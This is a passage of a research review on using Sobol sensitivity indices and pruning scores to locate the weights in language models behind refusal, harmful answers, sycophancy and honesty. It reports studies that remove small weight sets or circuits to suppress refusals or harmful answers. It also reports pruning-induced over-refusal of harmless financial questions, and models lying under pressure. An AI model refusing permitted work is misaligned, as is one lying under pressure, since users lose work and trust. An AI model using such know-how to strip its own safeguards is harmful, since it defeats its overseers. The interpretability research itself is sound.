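A few researchers have used variance-based indices to prune networks, nearly always small networks or groups of neurons. In *A Node Pruning Algorithm Based on a Fourier Amplitude Sensitivity Test Method*, Lauret, Fock and Mara (2006) used FAST to find the share of output variance due to each hidden neuron in a network with one hidden layer. They suggested removing the neurons with the smallest shares, using the 5% cut-off mentioned earlier. According to *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, the number of runs the method needs grows in proportion to the number of weights.

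Jęczmionek and Kowalski (2021), in *Flattening layer pruning in convolutional neural networks*, used Sobol indices and FAST to prune the flattening layer of image classification networks. This layer turns the features found by the convolutional layers into a single list of numbers for the classifier. They report that both methods can greatly reduce a network's size while keeping its accuracy relatively high.

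Two years later they switched to local gradients. In *Choice of the p-norm for high level classification features pruning* (2023), they explain that global methods such as Sobol had proved insufficient for state-of-the-art networks, because of the networks' complexity and the lack of software that could use graphics processors. They removed up to half of the features entering the classifier in six networks, then retrained the networks on smaller image collections. The best average result was a 0.8% gain in accuracy after removing 10% of the features. But they compared the pruned networks only with unpruned ones, so the gain doesn't show that using gradients was better than removing features at random.

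Miao and Matveev (2025) reached a similar conclusion about scale in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*. They used Sobol indices to choose among the eight inputs of a small network that predicts diabetes. Retrained on four of the most influential inputs, the network was about 80% accurate, compared with 82.5% for the original. They describe the method as practically impossible to apply to larger convolutional networks. This assessment is too pessimistic for first-order indices, which Portone and colleagues estimated for every weight of an image network, but fair for total indices of individual weights.

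The clearest published example of total indices for individual weights uses a network with 16 parameters. In *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models*, Ochnio and de Angelis (2025) trained this network, which has five hidden neurons, to approximate the cubic function $y = t^3 - 3t^2 + 2t + 5$. They varied each parameter by up to 1 in either direction and calculated its total index at 31 values of $t$, with $N = 8{,}192$. The usual pick-freeze formula gives 147,456 runs for each value of $t$.

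One study compared the Sobol indices with subinterval sensitivity, which involves no random sampling. This method divides the range of one parameter into 50 parts and uses interval arithmetic to calculate the range of possible outputs for each part. If these output ranges are much narrower than the output range for the whole interval, the parameter matters. The two methods largely agreed on the most important parameters, but the Sobol values were more spread out. The second neuron's bias (a constant added to its input) scored highest with both methods, at 0.87 for Sobol and 0.54 for subintervals. An analysis took about 600 seconds with Sobol and 300 with subintervals.

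Ochnio and de Angelis also added a sixth neuron that was never active for the values of $t$ they used. Both methods correctly gave its three parameters an index of zero. One of those parameters was 20, the largest in the network, so pruning by magnitude would have removed it last.

A low index doesn't make a weight safe to prune. In the same network, the weight from the first hidden neuron to the output is −13, and its total index rounds to 0.00 for every $t$. A change of 1 is small for a weight of that size, but setting it to zero moves the output at $t = -2$ from −18 to −5. Conversely, the third neuron's published parameters are all zero, so deleting it would change nothing, but its total indices reach 0.08. In an earlier abstract about the network, *Forward Sweep Interval Sensitivity in Neural Network Functional Approximation* (2025), Ochnio and de Angelis conclude that no parameter can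 be ignored without losing accuracy. That is right if the parameters can vary by 1, but it doesn't hold for deleting them.

Sobol indices for pruning would have to come from perturbations that include deletion, such as switching weights off at random. Even so, they would have to compete with much cheaper methods. Ballini, Muscarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Elimination-compensation pruning for fully-connected neural networks*, still use magnitude and the product of weight and gradient as baselines. Their own score is

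$$I_i = \min_{\Delta b}\, E_x\!\left[\left(w_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial w_i} - \Delta b\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial b}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where $y$ is the network's output and $\Delta b$ is a change to the bias of the neuron that the weight feeds into. Without the second term, this would be the weak-noise variance of each example's output under proportional noise, averaged over examples. The second term subtracts whatever a change in the bias can make up for.

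On two networks that classify digits, the larger with 54,912 weights, the team used this score to remove about half the weights without retraining and with little change in the loss. With retraining, they could remove 80% to 90%. They also tested deleting weights one at a time. This takes one run per weight, which they consider too slow for practical use, and computing total indices would take far longer.

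According to *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), the usual way to save memory in large language models is to store their weights in 4 bits. GPTQ, a standard method for this, uses the Hessian of each layer's reconstruction error, much as Optimal Brain Surgeon used the Hessian of the loss. No one seems to have published a comparison of variance-based pruning with GPTQ or Wanda on a language model, and Sobol indices require so many model runs that they are unlikely to be worth computing for pruning alone.

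### Pruning by activation variance

Some pruning methods use "variance" to mean how much a network's activations vary across many inputs while its weights stay fixed. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* describes methods that remove neurons whose output varies little between inputs, because an almost constant neuron can be replaced by a constant. A Sobol analysis of weights instead keeps the prompts fixed and changes the weights.

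Salfati shows that activation variance can be a misleading guide to which directions matter for a model's predictions. In GPT-2, just 2 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream carry 90% of its variance after block 3. When Salfati kept only the 8 highest-variance directions in blocks 3 to 8, which carry about 95% of the variance, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 47 to 3,441. Even with 256 directions and 99.9% of the variance, it was 145. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, the 128 directions with the most variance overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that best predicted the final block's output.

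*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) describes the same mismatch. Two directions in a model's final residual stream carry 90% of the variance but almost none of the function, which is spread over roughly 400 low-variance directions. The number of directions needed depends on what the analyst measures, ranging from about 5 to about 400 for the same activations.

Sobol indices depend on how the output responds, so none of this counts against them. Salfati proposes that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by its sensitivity. For small changes, a Sobol index has much the same form, with variance multiplied by the squared slope. Salfati finds that sensitivity is about equal in all directions and concludes that importance must be spread widely, but this doesn't follow. If sensitivity were equal, importance would be as concentrated as the variance. The projection results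 contradict that, so the sensitivity measurement, which is an average over tokens, probably misses something.

### Why a good pruning score can be a poor locator

Pruning removes weights that a network can lose without harm, while locating a behaviour means finding the weights that the behaviour depends on. A pruning score therefore has to be accurate mainly for the least important weights. Ranking the top tenth of weights in the wrong order doesn't change the pruned network, because all of them are kept. That order does matter for locating a behaviour. Sensitivity analysts call the first aim factor fixing and the second factor prioritisation. Ochnio and de Angelis suggest subinterval sensitivity for factor fixing and Sobol indices for factor prioritisation.

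Pruning and finding the source of a refusal also call for opposite treatment of weights that can replace each other. Suppose that two weights of size 1 sit at a minimum of the loss, with $H_{11} = H_{22} = 2$ and $H_{12} = 1.8$. Without the interaction, deleting one weight would raise the loss by 1 on both the Damage and the Surgeon score. The interaction lowers the Surgeon score to 0.19, because changing the other weight can offset most of the increase. In a Sobol analysis of the loss, the same interaction raises each weight's total index from 0.50 to 0.72. Treating a replaceable weight as expendable is right for pruning, but someone looking for the source of a refusal would want to find both weights.

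Retraining widens the gap between pruning scores and sensitivity indices. Le Cun and colleagues could delete about 60% of their network's weights with almost no loss of performance, provided they retrained it afterwards. Some of the deleted weights may have been useful before retraining let others replace them, so the result is weak evidence about which weights the original network relied on. The surviving weights are not necessarily special either. Ballini and colleagues note that random deletion, one of their baselines, occasionally gives reasonable results.

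A pruning score also depends on which quantity the analyst chose to protect, usually the overall loss. Le Cun and colleagues used scores based on squared error, which marked large groups of weights in an earlier digit network as expendable. After they removed a whole layer, the network's squared error on the training data rose tenfold, but it classified new digits slightly more accurately. In a language model, a weight needed for grammar will rank highly on a score based on general loss, whether or not it has any special connection with refusal.

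Pruning can still help with interpretation when it leaves very few weights. Hassibi and Stork cut one network from 58 weights to 14 without losing accuracy, and the remaining weights showed the logical rule that had generated its training data. *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability* (Abbasi-Asl, 2021) likewise presents removing filters from image networks as a way to help people understand them. Neither result carries over easily to a language model with 8 billion weights, because even 1% of them is 80 million.

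Researchers can make local scores more specific by calculating them on prompts that call for a refusal, as several safety studies have done. This works better for SNIP than for Wanda. SNIP can use the gradient of the refusal log-odds, so its score reflects a weight's effect on refusal itself. Wanda uses only the size of each weight and its inputs, so on harmful prompts it gives high scores to large weights with large inputs, and many of those weights may simply help the model read the prompt.

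## Evidence that a small set of weights carries refusal or harmful compliance

Several research teams have used local scores to select a set of weights linked to a model's safety behaviour, removed the whole set at once and observed what changed. The results are evidence about whether a small set of weights carries the behaviour, but no team computed Sobol indices, so they don't show how the effect divides among the weights or how strongly the weights interact. In 2024, one team estimated that about 3% of a model's weights were critical to its safety. A more recent estimate, for a related behaviour, is thousands of times smaller.

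A Sobol analysis would need far fewer runs if the set of weights were small. If all 8 billion weights of a model contributed equally to the variance, finding their first-order indices would take the roughly 320 billion runs calculated earlier. If only 80,000 weights, or 0.001% of the total, shared all the variance equally, each would have an index of 0.0000125. With 50 bins and a threshold of ten standard deviations, detecting an index of that size would take about 8 million runs, or about three months of computing at one second per run. The true number would be higher because perturbing all the other weights would also add variance.

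### The weights behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that enable a model to write a harmful answer, which may differ from the weights that make it refuse. They ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

Orgad and colleagues scored each weight with a version of SNIP that keeps the sign of the score, which separates weights that make a harmful answer more likely from weights that make it less likely. They averaged the scores over 412 harmful answers and considered only the weights whose removal would make those answers less likely.

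The team then ranked all the weights again on harmless instructions and spared any that scored highly, to protect the utility weights, which the model needs for ordinary tasks. They ignored the sign of the scores in this ranking because a weight that strongly affects ordinary tasks in either direction should be spared. They chose the two cut-offs using separate prompts, aiming for a low rate of harmful answers with little loss of accuracy on trivia questions.

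The remaining set contained roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Setting them to zero sharply reduced harmful answers in all three models. An automated classifier rated each answer from 0 to 1 and gave high scores only to specific, relevant content, so an incoherent answer scored low even if it wasn't a refusal. The test prompts came from a different collection than those used to score the weights.

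The size of the reduction depended on the test. In the most demanding test, Llama's average score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models still scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B). Across five further kinds of adversarial test, the reductions ranged from 32% to more than 99%. In one condition, the pruned Llama model scored slightly higher than the intact one (0.245 against 0.218). The set is clearly important, but the models keep some of the ability without it.

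Ordinary performance declined a little, with the largest drop in instruction following. Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on reasoning benchmarks from 63% to 58%. The smaller Qwen model lost about four points on each. The trivia result is less informative because the team chose the cut-offs partly to preserve trivia accuracy.

Part of that loss was over-refusal. Orgad and colleagues asked the models for harmless financial advice, which is close to topics that models learn to refuse, such as insider trading. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2% to 70%. The 14B Qwen model still answered nearly every question, but it apologised in 73% of its answers, up from none. Standard benchmarks showed almost none of this side effect.

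More frequent refusal explains only part of the reduction in harmful answers. When the team prevented the pruned models from refusing, the models often responded to harmful requests with repetitive or incoherent text, although their answers to trivia questions were about as coherent as before.

The effect of pruning also carried over between types of harm. The team scored weights on one type, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech, after discarding prompts that belonged to both. Harmful answers fell substantially for almost every pair. The sets for different types of harm shared many weights but had almost no overlap with a set for trivia questions. The role of the shared weights is less clear. They might represent harm in general, or they might help the model comply with any request that resembles the ones it learned to refuse. The over-refusal on financial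 advice fits the second possibility better.

### Controls for a claimed location

Removing any set of weights might damage a model, so a claim that particular weights carry a behavior needs comparisons with other sets. Orgad and colleagues first removed random sets with the same number of weights from each matrix and nearly the same distribution of weight sizes. In three random draws, neither harmful answers nor ordinary performance changed noticeably. This rules out the possibility that removing any 80,000 weights of similar size would have the same effect, but the test is easy to pass because removing so few random weights hardly affects anything.

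A more demanding control kept the top-ranked weights and removed the next-ranked ones. This also reduced harmful answers, though by less. The difference was modest in Llama and large in the Qwen models, and it grew in the harder tests. The scores therefore rank weights in a meaningful order, but no clear cutoff separates the set from the remaining weights, so its reported size depends partly on where the team chose to stop.

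The team also checked whether their method could isolate any ability they chose. They repeated the procedure with the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions in place of harmful answers. They found no separable set, because the models' ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to their factual accuracy. This suggests that the compactness of the harmful-answer set isn't just a product of the method. However, the procedure spares weights that matter for ordinary instructions, and many of those instructions probably require factual knowledge, so facts may have been harder to isolate. Orgad and colleagues don't claim that harmful answers are the only separable ability.

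Even a set that passes all these tests may support some other behaviour that nobody measured. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used a similar pruning test on factual sycophancy, the tendency to accept a user's false claim. Removing a tiny set of weights reduced sycophancy and left performance on standard benchmarks largely intact, but it also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. If the team had tested only the benchmarks, the weights would have looked specific to sycophancy. For refusal, the corresponding checks would cover related behaviours such as giving warnings, correcting a false premise or admitting ignorance.

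Orgad and colleagues state that their results show the selected weights are necessary for writing harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient. A model with all its other weights set to zero would not work, because writing a harmful answer also requires general language ability. The selected weights are necessary only in the trained model as it stands. Further fine-tuning restored much of the lost ability, though some of the new answers looked like harmful answers but had no usable content. The removed weights therefore can't have been the only store of the relevant knowledge.

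### How safety training concentrates the set

The set was much easier to separate in models with safety training. To compare models fairly, Orgad and colleagues varied the number of weights they removed and recorded the largest reduction in harmful answers for a given loss of trivia accuracy. When accuracy fell by at most five percentage points, they reduced the harmfulness score by up to 92% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B but by only up to 48% in the pretrained version.

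The pretrained Qwen models were an exception, with reductions of about 93%. They already refused many harmful requests, so their pretraining data probably included examples of refusal.

The OLMo-3-7B models have public checkpoints from every stage of training, which show when the change happens. The figures below come from tests in which the models could not refuse and lost at most ten points of trivia accuracy.

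| Checkpoint or model | Largest reduction in harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B after DPO | 94.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B after reinforcement learning | 95.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, without explicit safety training | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 97.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning mostly made OLMo refuse more often, and it helped less when the model could not refuse. After DPO, pruning impaired the harmful answers themselves. Orgad and colleagues suggest that safety training first adds a tendency to refuse and later concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in fewer weights. They acknowledge that only a controlled training experiment could show whether DPO was the cause, because each successive checkpoint also had more training overall.

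Model size also mattered. In the Qwen2.5 family, the team could not separate harmful answers from ordinary ability in the 1.5B-parameter model. They could in the 7B model, but with considerable side effects, and the separation was cleanest in the 14B and 32B models. This is a problem for testing Sobol analysis on a small model, where the computation would be manageable, because the compact set may not exist there.

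### Refusing and complying depend on different weights

Orgad and colleagues applied the same approach to three other abilities: refusing a harmful request, recognising that it is harmful, and explaining why. They compared the resulting sets of weights by intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. No pair of sets had an IoU above 0.033. Removing the weights for harmful answers left the models able to refuse, and removing weights for refusal left them able to write harmful answers.

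The choice of behaviour score therefore determines which set of weights an analysis could find. Refusal log-odds would point towards the weights for refusing, while a rating of how harmful the answers are would depend on both sets, because a model that refuses gets a low rating whether or not it could have written a harmful answer.

The separation was incomplete. Removing the weights for refusal also made models worse at explaining why a request was harmful. The team could not impair Llama's recognition of harm without also damaging its general language ability.

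The two behaviours also differ in where their weights lie. For refusal, removing the selected weights from only five to seven consecutive layers, or 11% to 16% of each model's layers, had about the same effect as removing them from every layer. For harmful answers, no range covering half the layers was enough in either Qwen model, and the shortest range that was enough in Llama covered 16 of its 32 layers.

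The sets of weights in these results are small in different ways. The set for harmful answers has very few weights, but they are spread through much of the network. The layer search for refusal used a selection method from the 2024 study that removes about 2,600 times as many weights, or between 1% and 3% of the model, but most of the effect comes from a few neighbouring layers. A grouped Sobol index for each layer might therefore locate refusal quite well but be of little use for locating the weights behind harmful answers.

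Orgad and colleagues also used their own scores to find a much smaller set of weights for refusal. Removing either set had similar effects on behaviour, yet they report an overlap of only 0.02% between the two in Llama. This figure is misleading as evidence that quite different weights can serve the same purpose, because the larger set is about 2,600 times the size of the smaller. If the figure is an intersection over union (IoU), like the team's other overlaps, it could not exceed 1/2,600, or about 0.04%, even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. An IoU of 0.02% would mean that about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger.

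A separate experiment examined emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad advice, such as risky investment tips, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Removing another sparse set of weights before fine-tuning reduced this spread, though the model still learned the bad advice. Removing the weights for harmful answers instead helped only occasionally. "Safety" thus covers several behaviours that depend on different weights, so a single safety region is unlikely to account for all of them.

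### Testing whether ten datasets give the same region

Li and colleagues propose three criteria that a safety region should meet:

- Reliability: changing the weights in the region changes how the model responds to safety-related requests.
- Locality: changing them leaves the model's other abilities intact.
- Convergent identifiability: different safety datasets lead to the same region.

The pruning experiments on harmful answers directly test reliability and locality, and the transfer between types of harm is indirect evidence of convergence. Li and colleagues point out that most earlier studies checked reliability and locality to some extent but not convergence, so they designed experiments to test it.

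They ran four published methods on ten datasets of harmful requests each, except where a method failed before that point. One method selects individual weights and comes in two versions, one using SNIP scores and the other using Wanda scores. SafeNeuron selects rows or columns of a weight matrix. NLSR selects weights within LoRA matrices, which are small additions to a model that developers train in place of the original weights. SafeLayer selects a run of consecutive layers. The overlap in the table is the IoU of all ten regions at once, which is the number of units in every region divided by the number in at least one.

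| Method | Unit | Overlap of the ten regions | Overlap after subtracting utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | row or column | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weight | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | layer | not reproduced | not reproduced |

The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cut-offs. On the two Llama-2 models, for example, the regions contained 1% to 9% of the weights.

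Li and colleagues reproduced only the first of SafeLayer's two stages. On all ten datasets, the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless requests began to diverge in the middle layers, as the original study had reported. The second stage determines the exact range of layers by scaling the weights of some layers up or down and counting how many harmless requests the model then refuses. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the original counts, for which no evaluation code was available. When they changed the set of harmless requests, the apparent boundary moved, and Llama-2 had several candidate boundaries between layers 16 and 29. These results suggest that a precise boundary may depend on the test. They don't directly contradict the finding that five to seven layers are enough to disable refusal, because that search removed selected weights and measured harmful answers.

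Much of the disagreement comes from the source of the prompts. Nine of the ten datasets were samples from one large collection, and the tenth was the dataset from the method's original study. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, adding the ninth sample last reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, so the region seemed to have settled. Adding the original dataset last reduced it by 23.7%. Testing a region only on fresh samples from the same source could easily make an unstable region look stable.

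The regions also depend on the subject of the prompts. Li and colleagues built five datasets that each covered one type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, the more similar two datasets were in meaning, the more their regions overlapped, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. With only ten pairs of datasets, some of these correlations could be due to chance.

### How much overlap to expect

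The overlaps are much higher than chance would produce, although Li and colleagues describe them as low to moderate, which they are relative to the ideal value of 1. The SNIP regions with 1% of the weights had an overlap of 0.28 to 0.29 on the Llama-2 models. Two random sets that each contain 1% of the weights would share about 0.01% of all weights and together cover 1.99%, for an IoU of about 0.005. For ten random sets, the expected overlap is practically zero.

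The IoU of ten sets is also a strict measure, because a weight counts as shared only if it appears in all ten. If ten sets of equal size have an IoU of 0.29, the shared weights make up between 31% of each set, if all the other weights appear in nine sets, and 80%, if they appear in only one. For Wanda's 0.57, the range is 60% to 93%. These figures are compatible with a substantial common core plus weights that vary with the data.

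Chance overlap is too low a baseline for Wanda, however, because one factor in its score, the size of the weight, is the same for every dataset. Large weights therefore tend to rank highly whatever the prompts are about. Weights whose inputs are large for almost any text would also tend to rank highly. SNIP is less affected because its gradient depends on the particular answer. A better baseline would be the overlap between regions found with harmful prompts and regions found with harmless ones.

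Subtracting the utility weights partly tests whether the safety regions overlap because they share weights that matter for any text. On Llama-2-7B, with 1% of the weights in each safety region and 2% in the utility region, subtraction reduced the overlap from 0.57 to 0.27 for Wanda and from 0.29 to 0.18 for SNIP. Wanda's overlap fell by more than half and SNIP's by 38%, as expected if such general-purpose weights made up more of Wanda's overlap.

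Li and colleagues interpret the lower overlap after subtraction as further evidence against a stable safety region. But the overlap can fall even if such a region exists. Suppose that each of the ten regions has 100 weights. All ten share 50 weights that the model needs for any prompt and 30 that produce refusals, and the other 20 in each region appear in no other region. The IoU is 80/280, or 0.29. Subtracting the 50 general weights leaves 30/230, or 0.13. The overlap more than halves, although all ten regions still share the same 30 refusal weights.

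An analyst would have to find those 30 weights among the 50 that remain in each region. Keeping only the weights that appear in all ten regions would work in this example, but it would discard any real refusal weight that narrowly missed one cut-off. An analyst could instead count how many regions each weight appears in. Neither approach shows whether the common weights matter. To test that, an analyst would have to remove them and compare the effect with that of removing the rest. Li and colleagues measured only which weights the methods selected, and they leave the relationship between overlap and safety behaviour to future work.

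The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues examined refusals, using unsigned scores and selecting at least 1% of the weights. Orgad and colleagues examined harmful answers, used signed scores and removed no more than about 0.001% of the weights. Harmful answers may depend on a compact set of weights, while refusals may have no stable set.

### Different circuits that produce the same refusals

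Low overlap would matter less if several different sets of weights could produce the same behavior. Li and colleagues raise the related possibility that other neurons take over when a safety region is frozen. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether the set is unique. It searched for refusal circuits, which are small sets of MLP neurons, with a neuron defined here as one row of an MLP matrix. With only a circuit's MLP neurons on, the model still refuses harmful requests, and with only those neurons off, it complies. The search learned which neurons to keep by trying many together, so it didn't depend on a separate local score for each.

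They found such circuits, each with under 1% of the parameters, in versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B from before the team's safety training. The intact models refused 16% to 48% of a set of harmful requests, while the isolated circuits refused all of them. The reported test used only harmful requests. Like the hybrid models in the transplant experiments, the circuits also need a test on harmless requests before the result can count as the evidence of sufficiency that pruning studies lack.

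Removing the circuits nearly abolished refusals, and here the random control was far from harmless:

| Model | Refusals, intact | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 1% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 1% | 42% |

In Qwen, a random set of the same size eliminated well over half of the refusals. Without that comparison, the team would have credited the circuit with the whole effect. They drew only one random set for each model, so the size of the control effect is uncertain.

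Yu and colleagues then ran several independent searches on the same Llama-3-8B checkpoint. Every search found a circuit that reproduced the refusals, but the average overlap between circuits, measured as intersection over union (IoU), was only 0.26. They conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly. Two circuits of equal size with an IoU of 0.26 share about 41% of their neurons, which is again far more than expected by chance.

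The redundancy may be narrower than the low overlap suggests. If two circuits were complete backups for each other, the model would still refuse after losing one. But the search selects circuits whose removal stops the model from refusing, so the neurons that belong only to the other circuit evidently aren't enough. The shared 41% probably includes neurons that refusal requires, while the rest may be interchangeable or irrelevant. Removing only the shared neurons, and then only the unshared ones, would test this.

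The circuits also changed during safety training, and after several steps the overlap with the original circuit was about 0.6. Each search started from the previous circuit, which favours similar results, so the true change may be larger. A map of the weights behind refusal could therefore be out of date after the next round of training.

Yu and colleagues also restricted safety training to the neurons of one circuit or to a random set of the same size. Averaged over four runs, Llama complied with 5% of harmful requests after training the circuit, compared with 20% after training random neurons and about 50% before training. The results for Qwen were 11% and 20%, and for Mistral 5% and 13%. The choice of neurons therefore mattered, but supervised fine-tuning of random neurons also taught the models to refuse most harmful requests. With DPO, training either set reduced Qwen's compliance on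 the same test to zero. Refusal may depend on a fairly small set of weights in a particular trained model even though many other sets could have learned to produce it.

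## Evidence on weights linked to honesty

In research on language models, "honesty" covers at least three behaviours: admitting ignorance, giving true answers, and not asserting what the model represents as false. If a model outputs "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, this is an error if it has learned that Sydney is the capital, but a lie if it has learned that the capital is Canberra and gives the wrong answer to agree with a user. A sensitivity index computed for one of these behaviours may not hold for the others.

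### Measuring honesty separately from knowledge

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. They define a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when the prompt doesn't push it towards a falsehood. Each of their 1,500 test cases pairs a prompt that pressures the model to say something false with neutral questions about the same fact. They ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they treat the model as having no belief and don't count its statement as a lie.

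Across 27 models from early 2025 and before, models trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). However, a contradiction can be misleading evidence of dishonesty. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) found that behaviour which looks deceptive can arise without the mechanism proposed to explain it. For example, a model that seems to change its secret answer in a guessing game may never have settled on one.

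Models also seem to represent different kinds of falsehood differently. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) to tell true statements from false ones in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as empirical facts, worked well on others, such as logic. They almost entirely failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's, scoring about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so the model represents something common to them. But pushing activations along a shared direction made performance slightly worse, while pushing them along directions specific to one kind of truth improved it. An analysis of factual accuracy could therefore miss the weights behind sycophantic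 lies.

### Restoring "I don't know" after fine-tuning

The most detailed study of weights and honesty is about how models admit ignorance. Fine-tuning a chat model on a question-answering task often makes it invent answers to questions it would previously have declined. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a model has lost the ability to recognize questions it can't answer, or only the tendency to say that it can't answer them.

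The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and then trained it briefly on examples of appropriate "I don't know" answers. Its honesty largely returned after 60 gradient updates. They also trained probes on the original model's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and these probes worked on the fine-tuned model without retraining. The information about which questions were answerable had therefore survived fine-tuning, although a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses it. The quick recovery is weaker evidence that this information survived, because 60 updates might also be enough to teach a habit of declining to answer.

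Their repair method, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration, returns selected neurons to their values from before fine-tuning. A neuron here is one row of a weight matrix. The method computes each neuron's Fisher score twice, on 128 honesty examples and on 128 examples of the new task, and ranks neurons by

$$r = s_{\text{hon}} \log\frac{s_{\text{hon}}}{s_{\text{task}}}.$$

A neuron ranks highly if it matters a great deal to honesty and much less to the task. The team took the top-ranked half of the neurons in each matrix, then kept only the 40% of matrices in which fine-tuning had changed those neurons most. The method locates honesty only loosely, because this selection contains 20% of the model's parameters, compared with at most about 0.001% in the set that Orgad and colleagues linked to harmful answers.

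Restoring these neurons alone creates a mismatch, because fine-tuning changed all the weights together and the rest keep their new values. Suppose an output is the sum of two weights, both originally 1. Fine-tuning changes them to 1.3 and 0.8, so the output moves from 2 to 2.1. Restoring only the first weight gives 1.8 and restoring only the second gives 2.3, both further from the original output than 2.1 is. Restoring both returns it to 2. If the second weight has to stay at 0.8 for the new task, the first should be 1.2, not 1, to bring the output back to 2.

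Shi and colleagues compute this kind of correction with a formula adapted from Optimal Brain Surgeon. The correction adjusts the restored neurons so that each matrix's output on honesty prompts is close to what it was before fine-tuning. It depends entirely on the off-diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian, which would be zero if the weights did not interact in producing the error. The correction would then be zero too, so any benefit from it is direct evidence of interaction, at least among weights in the same matrix.

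The benefit was large. The table gives averages over five honesty benchmarks for the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA. F1 measures how well the model identifies unanswerable questions, and the refusal gap is its refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus its rate on answerable ones, in percentage points.

| Neurons restored | Correction | F1 | Refusal gap | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7% |
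| Random | no | 54.2 | 23.0 | 29.7% |
| Selected | no | 66.0 | 33.1 | 30.4% |
| Random | yes | 65.4 | 36.3 | 29.6% |
| Selected | yes | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3% |

The refusal gap is a better measure than F1, because a model that declined every question on a test where half are unanswerable would have an F1 of 67 but a gap of zero. One of the rival methods had nearly the same scores on a benchmark of questions with false premises, with an F1 of 67 and a gap of 2. Restoring the selected neurons without the correction barely raised the gap on HotpotQA. It raised the gap more in a model fine-tuned on medical questions, from 34.6 to 41.8, and adding the correction brought it to 46.2.

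Restoring random neurons with the correction worked about as well on HotpotQA as restoring selected neurons without it. Performance depended both on which neurons the method restored and on how well the restored values fitted the rest of the network.

Shi and colleagues report that the method recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty, but this figure may be a relative gain over the fine-tuned model. F1 rose by 40% on HotpotQA and by 28% on the medical questions, an average of 34%. Neither calculation uses the score from before fine-tuning, which is needed to measure how much of the loss was recovered.

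### Neurons behind true answers

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied how models give true answers. They used a version of TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions, with one true and one false answer to each question, labelled A and B. To score a neuron, they moved its activation in 20 steps from a baseline to its actual value and added up its estimated effect on the probability of each answer. A candidate truth neuron had to score higher for the true answer than for the false one.

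The researchers analysed only questions that the model answered correctly, since a wrong answer might reflect missing knowledge. A neuron also had to be among the most influential on at least 40% of the questions. They chose candidate neurons using half of the questions and ran the statistical tests on the other half.

They then set the activations of the selected neurons to zero in six models. Each cell below gives the accuracy before and after zeroing, in per cent. The TruthfulQA column also gives the accuracy after zeroing the same number of random neurons.

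| Model | Neurons | TruthfulQA (random control) | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 → 58.6 (65.9) | 63.5 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 → 49.9 (55.5) | 58.6 → 55.2 | 51.9 → 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 → 49.4 (51.4) | 60.1 → 59.5 | 50.8 → 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 → 43.3 (62.1) | 70.2 → 62.4 | 61.3 → 53.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.1 → 50.0 (58.5) | 63.4 → 52.1 | 45.2 → 44.7 |
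| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 → 49.4 (61.9) | 59.1 → 49.9 | 58.7 → 55.7 |

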